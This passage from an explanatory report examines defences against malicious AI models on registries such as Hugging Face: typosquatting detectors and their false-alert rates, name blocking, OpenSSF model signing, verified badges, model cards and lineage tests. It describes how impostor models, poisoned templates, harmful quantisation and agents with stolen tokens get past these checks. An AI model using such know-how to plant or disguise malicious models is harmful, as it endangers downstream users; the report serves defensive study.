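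A competing team (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ConfuGuard on 2,337 cases from an enlarged version of this collection. Their paper, *AgentGuard*, reports in one table that 55% of ConfuGuard's alerts were correct, that it found 53% of the attacks, and that it cleared 51% of the honest packages. These figures are hard to reconcile because, given the mix of cases, the last two would make only about 29% of the alerts correct.

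AgentGuard, the team's own system, also compares the two packages' files and code. It scored 63% and 64% on these cases, but 98% and 92% on a set of mostly publicly documented attacks. A detector that does well on well-documented attacks may therefore do much worse on the cases analysts see every day.

Speed is a smaller problem. ConfuGuard took 6.8 seconds per package in the earlier version, and the metadata rules in the final version add 14 seconds on average. Hugging Face has grown by nearly 100,000 model repositories a month since January 2025. Even if each one needed 14 seconds, one copy of the program could apply the rules to a month's uploads in about 16 days.

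There is much less evidence about accuracy on Hugging Face. The known attacks in ConfuGuard's tests came from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, and the earlier version of the paper gives no separate accuracy figure for models. AgentGuard's database covers 34 registries, but not Hugging Face.

The most detailed Hugging Face example in the ConfuGuard paper is `TheBlock/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-GGUF`. It copied the name of TheBloke's converted model, which had 92,000 downloads a month, and used an account name two edits away from TheBloke's. Jiang and colleagues call it suspicious but don't report any malware in it. The example shows that ConfuGuard can spot a false account name even when the imitated model is itself adapted from someone else's.

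### Would it have caught the false OpenAI model?

Nobody has published a test of ConfuGuard on `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, so the following is a tentative inference from ConfuGuard's design.

The impostor copied the model's name exactly, so it could have escaped detection only through its account name. `Open-OSS` is four edits from `openai`, too many for the spelling check. To be flagged, the two names would have needed an embedding similarity of at least 0.9. Both begin with "open", which should raise their similarity, but FastText is poor at comparing short names. It gives `xml` and `yml` a similarity of only 0.7, although they differ by one letter. ConfuGuard could easily have failed to detect the resemblance.

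If the system had detected the similar name, the copied model card would have counted both for and against the impostor. One rule treats a nearly identical description as a sign of imitation, while another treats a nearly identical README file as a sign of a harmless copy. The card would also have met a third rule's test for a clear description. Another rule favours packages updated within the past 30 days, which includes every new repository. The outcome would have depended on the weight of each rule and on whether the language model or an analyst detected the added instruction to run a script.

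The false downloads could have helped the impostor avoid comparison with OpenAI's model. At its average rate, the repository would have passed 1,000 downloads in under five minutes and qualified as trusted. ConfuGuard would then have compared it only with models that had at least ten times as many downloads. By the time the impostor reached 244,000, OpenAI's model would have needed about 2.4 million for ConfuGuard to compare the two. The researchers acknowledge that attackers can inflate these numbers, and they remove a package from the trusted list only after someone notices it and analysts find it suspicious.

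Checking the name at upload avoids this problem, because a new repository has no downloads. But the check only works if the genuine model is already on the trusted list, and a new release may not be. A registry could add major publishers' new releases to the list immediately instead of waiting for downloads.

ConfuGuard would probably also have missed the other false models of 2026, since their account names didn't resemble the real publishers'. Without the account comparison, it could flag these models, but it could also flag any Qwen model converted by an honest developer.

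Another approach is to compare a model's name with its contents. The naming study by Jiang and colleagues introduces a tool called DARA, which loads a model's weights, traces how its layers connect and predicts what type of model it is. Its reported accuracy is 94% or more for the general type, such as BERT, but it is less reliable for finer details. A check like this could have exposed the fake `qwen2-tiny`, which contained no model, but it would not have caught `Mir2k`, who hid malware in a working copy of the right model. The registry would also have to isolate the check, since loading an unknown model can run harmful code.

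### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100,000 new repositories are impostors, and that a detector catches 90% of the impostors but wrongly flags 1% of the honest repositories. It would flag 45 impostors and about 1,000 honest repositories.

The detector catches 45 impostors. It also flags 1% of the 99,950 honest repositories, or about 1,000. About 4% of its roughly 1,045 alerts are therefore correct.

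If *p* is the share of impostors, *s* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest repositories that it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Reducing *f* makes a large difference:

| Honest repositories flagged | Impostors caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | About 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 45 | About 100 | 31% |
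| 0.01% | 45 | About 10 | 82% |

Improving *s* helps much less. If the detector caught all 50 impostors but still flagged 1% of honest repositories, the share of alerts that were correct would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

The assumed rate of one impostor in 2,000 may also be too high. The Internetware study of Hugging Face found about one suspicious look-alike model in 6,200. At that rate, only 1.4% of the alerts would be real.

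The Rust language's package registry, crates.io, has tried detecting deceptive names automatically. Inside Rust (2024) reports that people published 6,799 new packages there between 14 November 2023 and 22 January 2024. An automatic name check flagged 106 of them (1.6%), and two of those 106 (fewer than 2%) turned out to be malicious.

One person could still review the 1,045 alerts in the example. At ten minutes each, they would take about 174 hours, or roughly a month's work. Hugging Face gains about 100,000 model repositories in a month, so one full-time reviewer might be enough if the 1% rate held there. The detector would be a poor basis for automatic blocking, though, because it would turn away about 1,000 honest publishers to stop 45 impostors.

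### Blocking a name or reviewing it later

*One Detector Fits All*, by Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, notes that registry operators need a much lower false-positive rate than other users of malware detectors. PyPI blocks some names automatically but keeps its rules narrow. Since 2017 it has refused new packages named after modules in Python's standard library, according to LWN. It also has a list of prohibited names, ignores differences such as a hyphen in place of an underscore when comparing names, and rejects some names as too similar to an existing project. One user in the Python forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI* reports that PyPI refused `mcp-shield` because it was too similar to an existing name.

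Blocking protects everyone from the start, but narrow rules leave many deceptive names available. After Churilov disclosed names that language models invent, PyPI's security team replied that its rules still left 41 of them open to registration. Wider spelling rules would still miss some attacks. IQT's *pypi-scan*, which looks for names within two edits and for a few other patterns, could detect 27 of 40 past attacks on PyPI. Wider rules would also stop more honest developers. A ban on names one edit from a popular package's name would have ruled out `request` because of `requests`, whatever its author intended.

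npm compares spellings too, according to Jiang and colleagues. An attacker nevertheless managed to publish `@typescript_eslinter/eslint` there, with changes to both parts of the name.

On crates.io, the check runs when somebody publishes a package but doesn't delay publication, even for attackers. *A typosquatting retrospective* (Harvey, 2024) reports that during the trial, alerts went to two Rust Foundation staff members, and one or both of them examined the package. In February 2026, somebody published `polymarket-client-sdks`, one letter longer than the genuine name, and tried to steal users' credentials with it. The registry's team deleted the package and disabled the account after someone reported the package, according to Rust Blog's *crates.io* (2026).

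Another advantage of alerts over blocking is that the attacker doesn't see them. When a registry refuses a name, the attacker can keep trying variations until one is accepted, and learns something about the rules each time.

A false alert can do harm if it becomes public. ConfuGuard once flagged a package that had no README file and a name very similar to another package's. The flagged package belonged to one of the partner company's customers, who felt the warning had damaged their reputation. In response, the company added its customers to the approved list.

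Reviewers also need a policy for packages that have deceptive names but are not yet harmful. At the time IQT described its scanner, PyPI's administrators did not remove a package just because its name and description were nearly identical to another's. This practice protects honest developers but also lets an attacker keep a deceptive name until the malware is ready.

A registry could, for example, keep suspicious models off its trending list until someone has reviewed them, rather than block them. Honest developers could still publish and share their work, and those flagged by mistake would lose some publicity for a day or two. `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` would have lost its main source of attention if the detector had flagged it.

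## What does a publisher's signature prove?

Checking the publisher's name doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over the publisher's real account name. A digital signature can help, because making one requires the publisher's secret key or login, and a stranger who re-registers an abandoned account has neither. But the user has to check the signature and know whose signature to expect.

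The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for signing AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable release in April 2025. In June the group published the signature format as a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so other software could use it. Version 1.1.1 followed in October, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which still classes the tool as alpha software.

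### Signing and verifying, step by step

The publisher runs the tool on the folder that contains the finished model. The tool computes a hash of every file, then lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. For files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ and a hash function *H*, the manifest is

*M* = [(path₁, *H*(*f*₁)), …, (pathₙ, *H*(*f*ₙ))]

Signing uses a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to turn *M* into a signature. Anybody can use the public key to confirm that the signature belongs to *M*, but nobody can use it to sign something else. One signature covers the whole list, so it protects the weights, the configuration and any Python files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature goes into a separate file. The method therefore works for any model format and leaves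 the model unchanged.

To verify the model, the user's copy of the tool checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest's list. A changed weight file causes a mismatch. An added file, such as the `loader.py` script in the fake OpenAI release, should also cause one unless the user tells the tool to ignore it.

### Signing with a key or with a login

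Traditionally, a publisher creates one pair of keys and uses it for years. The publisher must keep the private key secret and give users the public key in a way they can trust. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, argues from thirty years of open-source experience that publishers don't look after their keys, and describes public key directories as full of expired and revoked keys.

Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Trail of Bits' *We sign code now* (2022) describes the first steps. The signing tool creates a temporary key pair on the signer's machine. The signer logs in with an existing account, and the login provider issues a token confirming their identity. The tool sends this token to Sigstore's certificate authority, along with proof that it holds the temporary private key.

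The authority returns a certificate that links the temporary key to the signer's email address or account. For an automated build system, the certificate names the build process instead. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, which is long enough to sign a model. The tool then deletes the private key, and the signature and certificate go into a public log where nobody can edit them.

Users mostly verify a model long after its signing certificate has expired. The log entry, or a timestamp from a separate service, shows that the publisher signed the model during the ten minutes the certificate was valid. Publishers can also search the log for signatures in their name that they did not make. *rh model signing*, the documentation for Red Hat's version of the tool, advises signers to do this, since these signatures go unnoticed unless someone reads the log.

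### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that a model's files have not changed since a particular identity signed them. It doesn't prove that the identity belongs to the publisher the user had in mind, that the model is safe, or what data it was trained on.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives the hash of a model. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it. A property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a test. An ordinary model signature makes only an integrity claim, and provenance and property claims are only assertions by the signer. In the guide's approach, users first decide whether they trust the signer, and withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false.

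A publisher can sign a harmful model without knowing it. If an intruder alters the weights after training but before signing, the signature will be valid for the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and again at publication.

The signer's identity matters most for typosquatting. IBM signs Granite language models through Sigstore, and its *Signature verification* tells users to check for the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`. Suppose an impostor opens a Hugging Face account with "granite" in its name, uploads an altered copy of a Granite model, and signs it using an ordinary webmail address. Sigstore would issue a signing certificate because the impostor controls that address.

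The impostor also copies IBM's model card, including the instructions for verifying the signature, and changes only the email address. A user who follows those instructions sees the check succeed, even though the model isn't IBM's. The hashes match, the certificate is genuine and the log has an entry for it.

If a user enters IBM's real address, the signature check on an impostor's model fails because the impostor can't log in as IBM. This is why the OpenSSF tool requires the user to supply an identity or key. The tool can sign with default settings, but verification has "no sensible defaults", according to Red Hat's documentation.

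The result of a check therefore depends on where the user got the expected identity:

| What the user downloads | Using the publisher's known identity | Using the identity that the repository gives |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor's model, signed by the impostor | Fails | Passes |
| A stranger's model under a reused namespace | Fails | Passes if the stranger signed it |
| A genuine model that an intruder altered on the registry | Fails | Passes if the intruder signed it again and edited the model card |
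| An old signed version in place of the current one | Passes | Passes |
| A harmful model that the publisher signed | Passes | Passes |
| An honest volunteer's conversion of a genuine model | Fails | Passes if the volunteer signed it |

### Where the expected identity comes from

The publisher's own website is the obvious source for the identity, since someone who imitates a Hugging Face account usually doesn't control the publisher's domain. The user still has to find the right website, and a search engine can lead to a fake one. Copying the identity by hand is practical for a company that depends on three or four models, but less so for someone who tries a new model every day.

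A registry could supply the identities instead. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype built by Google and its model registry, Kaggle. When a publisher uploads a model, Kaggle signs it through Sigstore with the uploader's Kaggle identity. Access rules determine who can sign for an organisation. Kaggle then checks the signature and displays the result, so neither the publisher nor the user has to do anything extra.

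The prototype's signature would show which Kaggle account uploaded a model. An account called `facebook-llama` would therefore get a valid signature as `facebook-llama`, even if Meta had nothing to do with it. Somebody who took over a publisher's account could also get valid signatures, because the registry signs for whoever has logged in. OpenSSF therefore goes too far when it concludes that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. The prototype does protect against tampering after the upload, including on other sites that copy the files.

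Software can also record the signer's identity when a user first downloads a model and warn the user if it later changes. SSH, a common program for logging in to remote computers, does this with servers. This method needs no list of publishers, and it would have caught a stranger replacing a model that the user already had. It can't help with the first download, which is when most impostors deceive people.

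A registry can make the same comparison for all its users. In November 2026, PyPI (2026) introduced a security tab on its project pages, with warnings for packages whose provenance has changed or disappeared.

### Reused names and compromised registries

A signature is most useful when the user has the right model name and knows who should have signed the model, but gets the wrong files. Suppose a company called DentalAI abandons its account, and a stranger re-registers it and replaces the company's cavity-finding model. If DentalAI had signed the original, and a clinic's software required DentalAI's signature, the software would reject the replacement. Signatures would also have helped if the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had altered a popular model, because their stolen tokens let them write to repositories but not sign as the publishers.

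Pinning a commit hash also protects against both attacks, but only for a version the user has already chosen. Nesbitt's *Signing is for the bad days* points out that a pinned hash can show that the files haven't changed, but not that they were the right files in the first place. A signature from an expected identity also works for the publisher's next version, whose hash nobody could have known in advance.

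Large registries have improved their own security, but Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that a registry's guarantees don't automatically carry over when software passes from one distributor to another. Model registries constantly copy from one another. A publisher's signature can travel with the copies, so users can check it wherever they downloaded the files.

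Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes two ways to get past a careless signature check. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, so the software must treat a missing signature as a failure. The attacker can also substitute an older version, perhaps one with a known flaw, or a different model by the same publisher, since both carry valid signatures from the expected identity. Kliukovkin would therefore also check the model's name and, where possible, its version, but lists protection against old versions as an open problem.

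### Stolen keys and new owners

A thief who steals a publisher's long-lived private key can sign anything in the publisher's name until users stop trusting that key. The publisher has to notify all of those users and usually re-sign its genuine models with a new key.

Sigstore leaves no lasting key to steal, but a thief who gets into the signer's login account can obtain certificates as that person. The public log records each certificate, so a publisher who watches the log can detect the misuse. If only one login token leaks, the damage should end when the certificate expires.

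A flaw broke that last protection. On 3 December 2026, *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, disclosed that Sigstore had accepted a degenerate public key, for which one fixed signature is valid for every message. An attacker with one stolen token could have obtained a certificate for this key and a timestamp for the fixed signature, then attached both to new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for its Go, Rust and Python software the same day. The OpenSSF tool depends on the Python version, so people who installed the tool before the fix should update that dependency too.

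A change of owner creates the opposite problem, because a legitimate model fails the check. If Dentalligence buys DentalAI and signs new versions under its own name, software set to accept only DentalAI's signature will reject them. DentalAI could prepare for this by signing a statement that names its successor. If users routinely approve every new identity, they will also approve an attacker's.

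Identities can be re-registered, just as account names can. If DentalAI had signed with an email address and later let its web domain lapse, a stranger could buy the domain, recreate the address and log in to Sigstore with it. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a similar problem at npm, whose settings for trusted build systems identified a code repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number. After a security report, npm made unvalidated settings expire after 48 hours.

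### Records of how a model was built

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where, how and from what a file was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a common framework for these statements. For a software package, an SLSA record names the source repository, the exact commit and the automated process that built the package. Steindler writes in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* that such records can also link to the build instructions and logs, so others can investigate what happened.

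In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. They first published malicious releases through the project's own automated process, which gave them valid attestations. The releases they later uploaded with a leaked token had no attestations. Nesbitt explains that this difference let investigators tell the two groups apart. Software that required an attestation would have rejected the second group but installed the first.

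Models are harder to describe in this way. The OpenSSF signing project includes separate software that produces SLSA records for models, but only for work done on GitHub's build service or Google Cloud. A company that trains on its own computers would need another method. An SLSA record could list hashes of the training data, which would help investigators trace a poisoned dataset to the models that used it. The list wouldn't show that the data was harmless, and outsiders can rarely repeat the training to check it.

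### Converted models and unsigned parts

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and configuration files. An attacker could then change the model's behaviour through a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release prevents this, but the paper found that publishers on open registries rarely do so, because they expect to keep editing the templates and configuration files.

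The publisher's signature doesn't cover a quantised GGUF version made by a volunteer. The volunteer can sign the new file, but a dishonest volunteer could sign a tampered file just as easily.

To connect a converted file to the signed original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because the format has no place to note the compiler and processor settings. By comparison, Debian, a version of Linux, can reproduce more than 96% of its packages.

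Quantised files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories that gave relatively full information, and at first could not recreate any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After they worked out two missing details, a calculation setting and exactly how each part of the model was treated, they recreated seven of eight quantised files exactly. One compiler setting also made the results identical on every system they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

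Repeating a conversion and getting an exact match with the published file does not protect against the *Mind the Gap* attack, in which an honest conversion makes the model harmful. The repeated conversion would produce the same harmful file and appear to confirm that the published one is sound.

### Who signs and who checks

Nvidia has signed every model published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM signs its Granite models. A publisher can upload an OMS signature to Hugging Face as an ordinary file, but the standard loading call ignores it.

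Hugging Face also supports an older kind of signature, on commits. Its *Signing commits with GPG* explains that users can sign their changes with GPG, an encryption program, and register their keys so that the site marks the commits as verified. The signature covers the whole repository at that moment, not just the latest edit. But signing is optional, and an impostor can register a key as easily as anyone else. Someone who takes over an account could probably add a key too.

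The verified mark is also hard to check independently. In an older forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, Hugging Face's staff confirmed that the site had no public place to find users' keys. A user who checked a commit locally could therefore get a different result from the website's. The `from_pretrained` call downloads the model's files without the signed commit, so most users don't have the signature to check.

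Few publishers seem to have signed their work. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) cites Jiang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the signing rate on Hugging Face was low. It also cites Kuppusamy and colleagues, who reported in 2016 that only about 4% of PyPI projects listed a signature, and Woodruff, who found in 2023 that many PyPI signatures were of low quality, for example because the public key was missing.

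Even when packages on older registries are signed, the software often doesn't check the signatures by default. RubyGems has long supported signed packages, but its installer checks the signatures only if the user asks for a particular trust policy. PyPI stopped accepting GPG-style signatures in May 2023, and it and several other registries have since adopted Sigstore attestations. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* dates the adoption to May 2024 for Homebrew, November 2024 for PyPI and January 2025 for Maven Central, a Java registry.

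Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect a compromised registry inserting malicious code into legitimate packages. Fewer than half used lockfiles (records of the exact versions a project uses) that checked for tampering by default, and only two verified every package they downloaded. These results cover only automatic checks. Probably few people run an extra check by hand, but Ryan did not measure how many.

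Linux distributions are the main exception. Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines from source code that approved contributors submit, then sign the results. The installer needs only the distribution's keys, not those of thousands of publishers. Hugging Face can't easily copy this because it accepts finished models from anyone with an account.

Users still mostly have to verify model signatures themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's software for running models on servers compares checksums automatically, but users must verify the publisher's signature separately with the OpenSSF tool. Kliukovkin found the same gap in other such software. An add-on for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, partly closes the gap by checking a model's signature before the model starts, but only for applications that administrators select.

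Kliukovkin has proposed building the signature check into KServe, a widely used program for serving models, and measured part of the time it would add. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model during the download added less than 0.1% to the download time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%. Kliukovkin had not yet measured how long verifying the signature itself takes, and in July 2026 KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

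## What do verified badges, canonical names and model cards guarantee?

Most people never check a model's signature. They judge the model by what Hugging Face shows them, mainly the publisher's name, any badge beside it, and the model card. Hugging Face awards the badge, but publishers choose their own names, and whoever uploads a model writes its card.

### Verified badges

An organisation earns a verified badge by showing Hugging Face that it controls a web domain. The check appears to rely on the email-domain setting, which requires the administrator to have an email address at that domain. An ordinary staff address may therefore be enough, even if its holder has no authority over the company's AI work. GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization* describes a similar badge. To earn it, an organisation must add a code to the domain's DNS records, which direct traffic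 to the domain and which few employees can edit.

The badge doesn't measure reputation. The *Martinomics* page on Hugging Face has one member and no published models, and it shows the badge next to the company's domain, martinomics.dev. Nothing about the company looks suspicious, and the badge is correct. But an impostor might get a badge just as easily by buying a domain that matches a false name. Because the domain appears beside the badge, a careful visitor could still notice that it isn't the real company's.

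A verified organisation may also publish models it didn't create. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists MLX Community and Unsloth AI among the most followed verified organisations, and both publish converted versions of other companies' models. In their interview study, Jiang and colleagues found that any member with write access could change every model an organisation owned. The badge therefore covers the work of people whose identity Hugging Face may never have checked.

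A verified badge also doesn't protect against stolen credentials, because it stays in place while an intruder uses the account. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes two takeovers on npm. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm used maintainers' stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their real names. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the TanStack project's release process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. These cases show that attackers can hijack a trusted publisher, but not how often it happens.

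Users can also confuse the badge with other marks. Hugging Face labels signed commits "verified" and shows which organisations pay for a Team or Enterprise plan. Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* offers a tick for test results submitted through an account belonging to the organisation. The tick shows who submitted the results, but not whether they are correct.

### How many organisations have a badge?

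In a 2023 study, Jiang and colleagues found that 199 of 6,243 organisations on Hugging Face (3.19%) were verified. Only two of the 199 had a repository with signed commits.

Hugging Face does not appear to have published a comparable figure since. The closest is from its March review (Hugging Face, 2026), which reports that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts. That is more than 150 companies, which is still fewer than the earlier count of verified organisations of all kinds. The site has grown greatly since then, and a user-compiled list of its organisations has about 388,000 entries, according to the compiler's Hugging Face profile page, *Emil Rugenstein*. The Fortune 500 figure gives almost no indication of how many of the other organisations are verified.

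If most honest organisations still don't have a badge, a missing badge is weak evidence against an organisation. It is stronger evidence when the user knows that the real publisher has one.

*Onions in the ATmosphere* (2026) examines verification on the social network Bluesky, which introduced badges in April 2025. Bluesky itself had verified 6,694 accounts, or 85% of those with a badge, and nineteen other approved verifiers, mostly news organisations, had verified the rest. The paper argues that a badge can't easily be both widely available and reassuring. If everyone had one, it would show only that each account was genuinely its owner's. On Hugging Face, an impostor with a domain could get such a badge too.

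### Can a program see the badge?

In 2024, Protect AI warned that code downloading a model had no way to tell whether it came from a verified organisation. This partly changed in October 2025, when Hugging Face released a version of its Python library with a new function, `get_organization_overview`, whose result includes an `is_verified` value. A program can now look up the organisation named before the slash in a model's name and stop if the value is false.

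Developers who want to check that a model's publisher is verified have to write the check themselves. Hugging Face's library documentation shows no verification field in model records and no option in the download function to require a verified publisher. It shows no such field in personal account records either, so the check can't assess individuals such as TheBloke, whose model conversions many people use.

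The example result that Hugging Face published for the new function also leaves out the domain. A program that accepts every verified organisation would therefore accept an impostor who had verified their own domain. Combining the badge with a list of approved names would prevent this, although the list would provide most of the protection.

The lookup could also help against namespace reuse. It returns a 404 error if an organisation no longer exists, even though a download under the old name may still succeed through a redirect. A company that ran the lookup regularly could learn that a publisher had closed its account, perhaps before a stranger registered the name.

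### Canonical names

Some of the oldest models on Hugging Face once had no namespace. Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, was called `bert-base-uncased`. Hugging Face later moved these models into namespaces, so BERT became `google-bert/bert-base-uncased` and OpenAI's `gpt2` became `openai-community/gpt2`. The old names still work, and Hugging Face still uses `bert-base-uncased` in its documentation examples.

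Moving away from one-part names made model names less ambiguous. A one-part name doesn't show who published a model, and it looks just like the name of a local folder.

However, the old names were harder to imitate. If a user creates a repository with a one-part name, the library puts it under that user's account, so a stranger can't register an unprefixed misspelling of `bert-base-uncased`. Anyone who mistypes the old name gets an error, while a typo in `google-bert` may lead to somebody else's account.

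The new prefix can also mislead, because Google doesn't run `google-bert`. Hugging Face's *BERT community* says that Hugging Face's own Transformers team maintains the account, which holds BERT models from before the Hub existed. Google describes a different account, `google`, as its official organisation. In Hugging Face's *BERT release* collection, `google` lists the `google-bert` models, which connects the two accounts. A link from `google-bert` to `google` would prove nothing, because any impostor can link to Google.

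A user who learns that `google-bert` is legitimate has less reason to doubt other accounts whose names begin with `google-`. Several companies have more than one real namespace. Meta, for example, publishes models as both `facebook` and `meta-llama`, so users could easily mistake `facebook-llama` for a third. A prefix shows where one model is hosted, but users can't get a complete list of the publisher's accounts from it.

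New releases are harder still, because nobody has had time to learn the right name. Jiang and colleagues warned in 2023 that every new type of model creates gaps that attackers can fill. An attacker could look for unpublished combinations of architecture and training data, then pose as a legitimate organisation and upload a malicious model. `Mir2k`'s empty repositories, such as `Qwen4-27B`, may have been part of a similar plan. The release announcement on the publisher's own website is usually the best place to find the right name.

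### Domains as part of the name

Two older software systems put a domain in the package name. A module for the Go programming language has a name such as `golang.org/x/text`, and Go's tools can use that address to find the code. On Maven Central, names usually begin with a reversed domain, as in `com.google.guava`, and publishers must prove they control the domain before using it.

Under either system, the domain is visible to every person and program that uses the name, without the need to look up a badge. A fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter would have needed a domain other than `openai.com`. Many people know that address but couldn't say whether OpenAI's Hugging Face account is `openai`, `open-ai` or `openai-community`.

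If a domain's owner lets it expire, a buyer may be able to claim the software names that depend on it. Attackers can also register look-alike domains, which brings back the problem of near-identical spelling. Many developers have no domain and use the address of their GitHub account, so their software's names last only as long as that account does. Go reduces the danger with a public record of hashes, which normally exposes any change to a version that people already use, but the record doesn't help users judge whether to trust a domain's new owner when a new version appears.

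### What a model card states and what the registry computes

A model's page shows the uploader's statements close to information that Hugging Face adds. Hugging Face's documentation partly separates the two, with one field for the card's metadata and others for values such as the creation date and the number of downloads.

| What the page shows | Where it comes from | Does an exact copy look the same? |
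|---|---|---|
| Description, authors and links | The uploader | Yes |
| Licence | The uploader | Yes |
| Base model | The uploader | Yes |
| Link to a research paper | Hugging Face, from links in the card | Yes |
| Number of weights | Hugging Face, from the safetensors files | Yes |
| Creation date | Hugging Face | No |
| Likes and downloads | Hugging Face, from activity on the site | Not at first, but the uploader can inflate them |

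Metadata that Hugging Face computes may still depend on what the uploader wrote. If an impostor copies a model card that cites OpenAI's paper, Hugging Face can attach the same paper to the impostor's model. The creation date is more useful, though it hardly helps with a newly released model. A repository that claims to be the original BERT but was created last week is obviously a later copy.

Copied cards are also harder to spot because genuine cards are often poor, and one copied from a large company can easily look better than most of them. Jiang and colleagues found that the ninth most downloaded model on the site, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no card at all. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which only 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence.

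A verified badge does not guarantee complete licence documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* examined 462 items that the leading verified organisations had labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any use. Only seven (1.5%) included both the licence text and a copyright notice, and none of Google's 116 items or Meta's 133 did. The licence labels may still be accurate, and a missing licence file does not suggest that the uploader is an impostor.

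### Base-model declarations

Uploaders can declare which model theirs came from. The card for ggerganov's *bert-base-uncased*, for example, lists `google-bert/bert-base-uncased` as the base model, but anyone could write the same line on a card for unrelated weights. Hugging Face marks the commit that added the card as "verified", but that mark concerns only the commit's signature.

Base-model declarations matter more now that people can search by them. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced a "Base only" filter in May, which hides adapted, merged and quantised models. The announcement doesn't mention any check against the weights. If the filter relies on what uploaders declare, it would hide an honest volunteer's upload that names its base model but still show an impostor's upload that omits it. An exact copy of an original model's card would omit it too, because the original has no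 base model to declare.

### Testing a model's lineage

A registry could test these declarations instead of relying on them. The simplest check looks only at the type of model. DARA, the tool from Jiang and colleagues, takes 0.19 milliseconds per model in its fastest version, but it can't show whether a BERT model's weights came from Google.

Comparing the weights themselves gives stronger evidence. Developers usually adapt a model by starting with its weights and changing them slightly, so the result stays close to the original. Suppose the change to a layer is a tenth as large as the layer's original weights and points in an unrelated direction. The cosine similarity of the old and new weights is then

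1 / √(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.995

Two models trained separately start from different random numbers. If their weights behaved like *n* independent random numbers with an average of zero, their similarity would typically be about 1/√*n* in size. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that is about 0.0002. Real weights aren't perfectly random, but similarity still distinguishes most adapted models from unrelated ones.

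Someone can hide a model's origin from this simple comparison by reordering the units within the model's layers, which need not change its answers. Researchers have therefore also developed tests that need only the answers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses public models adapted from originals such as Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3 8B, including some that developers had fine-tuned, pruned or merged.

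The paper's list of models also shows that a model's name reveals little about which model it was derived from. `ffang2025/Affine-fang-v2` is derived from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but its name doesn't mention Qwen. `indicnode/Qwen3-1.7B` is derived from the same base model, but the part of its name after the slash is identical to the name of a different model that Qwen publishes.

Ownership tests are meant to catch people who hide where a model came from, but an impostor wants users to see the connection. A lineage test would correctly confirm that PoisonGPT came from GPT-J-6B. Like DARA, it could also pass a working copy with malware hidden in the file.

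### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, licences and software. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for listing the parts of ordinary software, can also describe models and datasets. When someone discovers a problem with a model, the list helps a company find every product that depends on it.

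A program that fills in the list from a model card repeats the uploader's claims in a new format, which doesn't make them true. For most models, it will find no training data to list. An entry that gives a file's hash is better because anyone can check the hash against the file. Signing the list would only show who made the claims.

### Likes, downloads and trending rank

Hugging Face itself counts likes and downloads, and its library lets programs read both, along with a trending score. The counts record activity, which an attacker can create or buy, as the false OpenAI release showed.

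Faking enough activity to stand out takes little effort because, according to Hugging Face, about half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Imitating the popularity of a long-popular model is harder. For example, `google-bert/bert-base-uncased` has had more than 40 million downloads in a month.

Users can't make this comparison for a new release. Hugging Face reports that interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately after release, so the largest audience arrives before the genuine version has built up a record.

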